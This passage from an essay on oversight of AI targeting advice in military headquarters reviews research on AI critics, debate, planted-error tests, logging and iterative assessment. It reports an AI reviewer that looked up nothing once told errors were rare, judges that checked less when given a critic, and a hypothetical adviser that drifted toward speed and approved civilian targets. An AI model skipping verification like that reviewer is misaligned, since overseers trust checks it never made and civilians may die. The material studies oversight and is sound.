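### AI critics and debate

A War on the Rocks article proposes using AI as a "live red team" that would continually test recommended targets against legal, ethical and strategic criteria. A red team is a group that plays the opponent to find weaknesses. The article also warns that questioning a machine's reasoning can use up the time the machine saved.

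*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested critics on programming problems and logic puzzles with known answers. A strong model proposed a solution and argued for it, and a weaker model judged whether it was right. In some runs, the strong model also acted as a critic, which could agree or disagree with the solution. The five pairs of models included Gemini 3.1 Pro judged by Gemini 3 Flash, and Claude Opus 4.6 judged by Opus 4.5.

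The critic helped in three of the five pairs, where it cut the share of wrong solutions that the judge accepted by about 7 to 10 percentage points and led the judge to reject hardly any more right ones. A single critique produced almost all of this gain, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable. On the programming problems, the researchers also tried a second adviser that argued for its own solution instead of criticising the first. This did not help as much as the critic, because it gave the judge another argument for a solution but no independent check.

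In the two pairs where the critic didn't help, it was no better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions. The judges also checked less for themselves. In a sample of one judge's correct verdicts, the judge had worked through the problem itself in 67 to 82 percent of cases without a critic, but in only 16 to 31 percent with one. An officer might do the same and treat "the critic found nothing" as if it were evidence about the building. Five pairs are too few to support a general rule, but before buying a critic, an army could also test whether it spots more errors than the officers do and whether the officers check what it tells them.

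Elasky and colleagues let their critic agree. If 50 of every 1,000 recommendations were wrong, a critic that had to argue against all of them would write 950 objections to sound ones, and officers would soon stop reading its objections. The critic should be free to report that it has no objection, and each objection it does make should name a fact that the officer can look up.

Debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a judge decides between them, has also had mixed results. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 507 people on claims about little-known science and technology, with Claude Opus 4.5 arguing both sides. About half the participants began with a false belief about the general topic. After reading a debate, people's accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. When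 a single AI adviser argued for one answer, accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

That result favours debate over one-sided advice, such as a one-page report recommending a strike. But 57.6 percent is still poor, because guessing between two answers would be right half the time. Groups did better, reaching 65.3 percent, when they combined their members' separate answers and gave more weight to the confident ones. Discussion after the debate added nothing. A headquarters with three reviewers should therefore probably collect their answers separately before they confer.

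The results were less encouraging for AI judges. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8 to 90.4 percent, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent, though the fall may have been due to chance. Carro and colleagues also set up panels of AI judges and told each judge to hold either a true or a false belief about the topic. Requiring three copies of the same model to agree lowered their accuracy from 49 to 44 percent. Discussion raised accuracy from 58 to 64 percent in panels of seven that mixed different models and invented personas, while accuracy fell from 51 to 48 percent in panels of seven copies of one model. The results fit the arithmetic above, since copies of one model add little independent judgement.

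AI reviewers can also become less thorough. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5.5 checked financial summaries written by AI. It could look up each figure, at a stated three minutes per lookup, while a missed error would waste ten hours. When the researchers told it that only 2 percent of the figures were wrong, it looked up nothing in three cases out of four. Under those conditions, checking every figure would have taken more time than it saved, though checking some would still have been worthwhile. An army that uses such a reviewer should be careful what it tells the model about how rare errors are and how serious a mistake would be.

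None of these experiments involved a critic working from a false record. If the system and its critic both read that a warehouse stores weapons, they may never discover that it stores flour. A critic with different sources would have a better chance of catching the error. Even one that only searched public sources for each address might have found the school in Minab.

### Planted errors

Airports test their screeners by adding pictures of guns, knives and bombs to X-ray images of real bags. If a screener misses one, she sees a message saying so (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005, *Using Threat Image Projection Data For Assessing Individual Screener Performance*). If she presses the alarm button, the system shows whether the object was planted. If it was, she inspects the bag again without it. Schwaninger and Wales trace the idea to suggestions about radar monitors that Donald Broadbent, a British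 psychologist, mentioned in 1964.

A headquarters could do the same with target files. *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026) describes a suitable procedure for testing judgement in science. Testers first establish the right answer independently and keep a verified copy, then introduce one known error. For targets, they could take a file on a building whose use they know for certain and swap its recent image for one of a different building. They should also include unaltered files to measure how many sound recommendations the reviewers reject.

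Suppose reviewers catch 42 of 60 planted errors, or 70 percent. Chance affects a result from only 60 cases, and the 95 percent interval (using Wilson's formula for proportions) is about 57 to 80 percent. The commander can be fairly sure that his staff catch more than half of such errors, but he can't tell whether they miss one in five or two in five. With 240 planted errors and the same catch rate, the interval would narrow to about 64 to 75 percent.

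*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that planted errors measure real checking ability. The study analysed 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. Screeners who caught more of these images were also more likely to stop people whom the airport had sent through security with real prohibited items. About 100 planted images per screener gave a score reliable enough for a first indication of performance, as long as the images weren't too easy. The researchers advise a higher standard of reliability when a score has consequences for the screener, which required more than 200 images on average.

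A single target reviewer would be unlikely to see that many planted errors. The airport planted an object in about 3 percent of images. At that rate, an officer who reviews eight files a day would see a planted error about once every four days and would need more than 400 shifts to see 100. A headquarters that reviews 300 files a day would see about nine a day, so it could reach 60 within a week. Planted errors therefore work better for testing a whole headquarters than for grading individual officers.

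Tests with planted errors also tend to overstate how well people perform. Screeners caught a larger share of the planted objects than of the real ones, which were harder to spot. Testers can plant only the kinds of error they think of, and they would learn little about how staff handle a label that is six years old by putting an obvious school on the target list.

The most serious objection is that someone might act on a planted target. Missing a plant at an airport harms nobody because there is no bomb in the bag, but a planted building that reviewers wrongly approve in a headquarters could be passed to a pilot. The review software should therefore remove every plant after the reviewer's decision, and the separate system that issues orders should reject the plant's number. If each safeguard independently fails for one plant in 10,000, both will fail for one in 100 million. But if both rely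 on the same list of plants, one missing entry makes both fail. An army that can't keep the safeguards separate should run the tests on a training network, even though reviewers who know they are being tested will probably take more care.

Feedback can mislead as well. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who are used to planted test items may assume that a bag is safe once the system shows that it contains none. An officer who questions a target and learns that it wasn't a test might likewise take this as confirmation that the target is valid, so the software should still require someone to answer her question.

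### Logs and repeated assessment

A useful log records which data and model version produced a recommendation, what the officer saw, which files she opened, and what she decided. It can help prevent another bad strike, though it can't stop the first. War on the Rocks notes that investigators reviewing the 2021 drone strike in Kabul could reconstruct what the analysts saw and assumed, and that such learning is impossible when nobody can follow a system's reasoning. Assaad and Dorsey want auditability required from the design stage. Recording takes little time, but a log of opened files can't show whether the officer understood them.

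Someone also has to read the logs and act on them. *Iterative Assessment for Military Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems* (Kwik, 2025) proposes that armies keep assessing a system for as long as they use it. Kwik imagines a language model that advises officers on targets. Under pressure, the officers write urgent prompts, and the model starts to favour speed over accuracy, a problem no test had revealed. They use it for a month before an outside organisation reports that many of the approved targets were civilian.

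Rules for repeating a weapons review usually apply when the system changes, but in Kwik's example the model is the same and people have only learned something new about it. Kwik therefore proposes treating every review as provisional and revising it as evidence comes in. Staff would find out whom each strike had harmed, and units would report mistakes to one another as well as to their superiors. If ten units each see one odd misidentification, each may dismiss it as an accident, but someone who reads all ten reports may see a pattern.

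Commanders would then act before anyone knew the cause. Kwik would suspend the imagined adviser at once. Even if engineers traced the fault to urgent wording, he thinks it would be most prudent to retire the adviser until they had tested how other emotions in a prompt affect its answers.

The proposal has not been tested in a trial, and its examples are hypothetical. Kwik says commercial software and drug certification already use similar methods. He accepts that the work takes a lot of time and staff, and that investigating civilian harm after every attack may divert resources from other operations. According to research he cites, American assessments after a strike have often focused mainly on whether it achieved its military aim.

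Armies also have little incentive to look for mistakes. Kwik doesn't claim that the law requires his whole scheme, but he argues that continuing to use a system after clear warnings would be unreasonable. An army that collects no reports gets no warnings, so it can keep calling each mistake an accident. Probasco and colleagues suggest giving each unit an AI safety officer who records incidents, and making some of the reports public.

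### When a delay costs lives

Any measure that delays a strike may lead to deaths on the attacker's own side. Suppose a mandatory pause lasts ten minutes, and the targeted launcher fires at a barracks in the ninth. The commander will know by evening how many of his soldiers died, but news of a wrongly struck house may take weeks to reach him, if it ever does. Pressure within the army will therefore mostly favour speed, even when caution would save more people.

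The objection that checks cause delay is strong for strikes on launchers and strikes to protect troops under fire. Setting limits, training staff and mapping clinics beforehand don't delay an urgent strike, and keeping logs barely does. Mandatory pauses, hiding the AI's labels from reviewers and adding a second reviewer are better suited to planned strikes.

Some cases will fall in between, so a forced stop needs an override. An officer could skip the stop if she records why the strike can't wait, and someone outside her chain of command could read her reasons the next day. The arrangement is probably working if most overrides concern launchers, but if officers start to override the stop for bridges and warehouses, the army should treat that as a warning that it has stopped checking.
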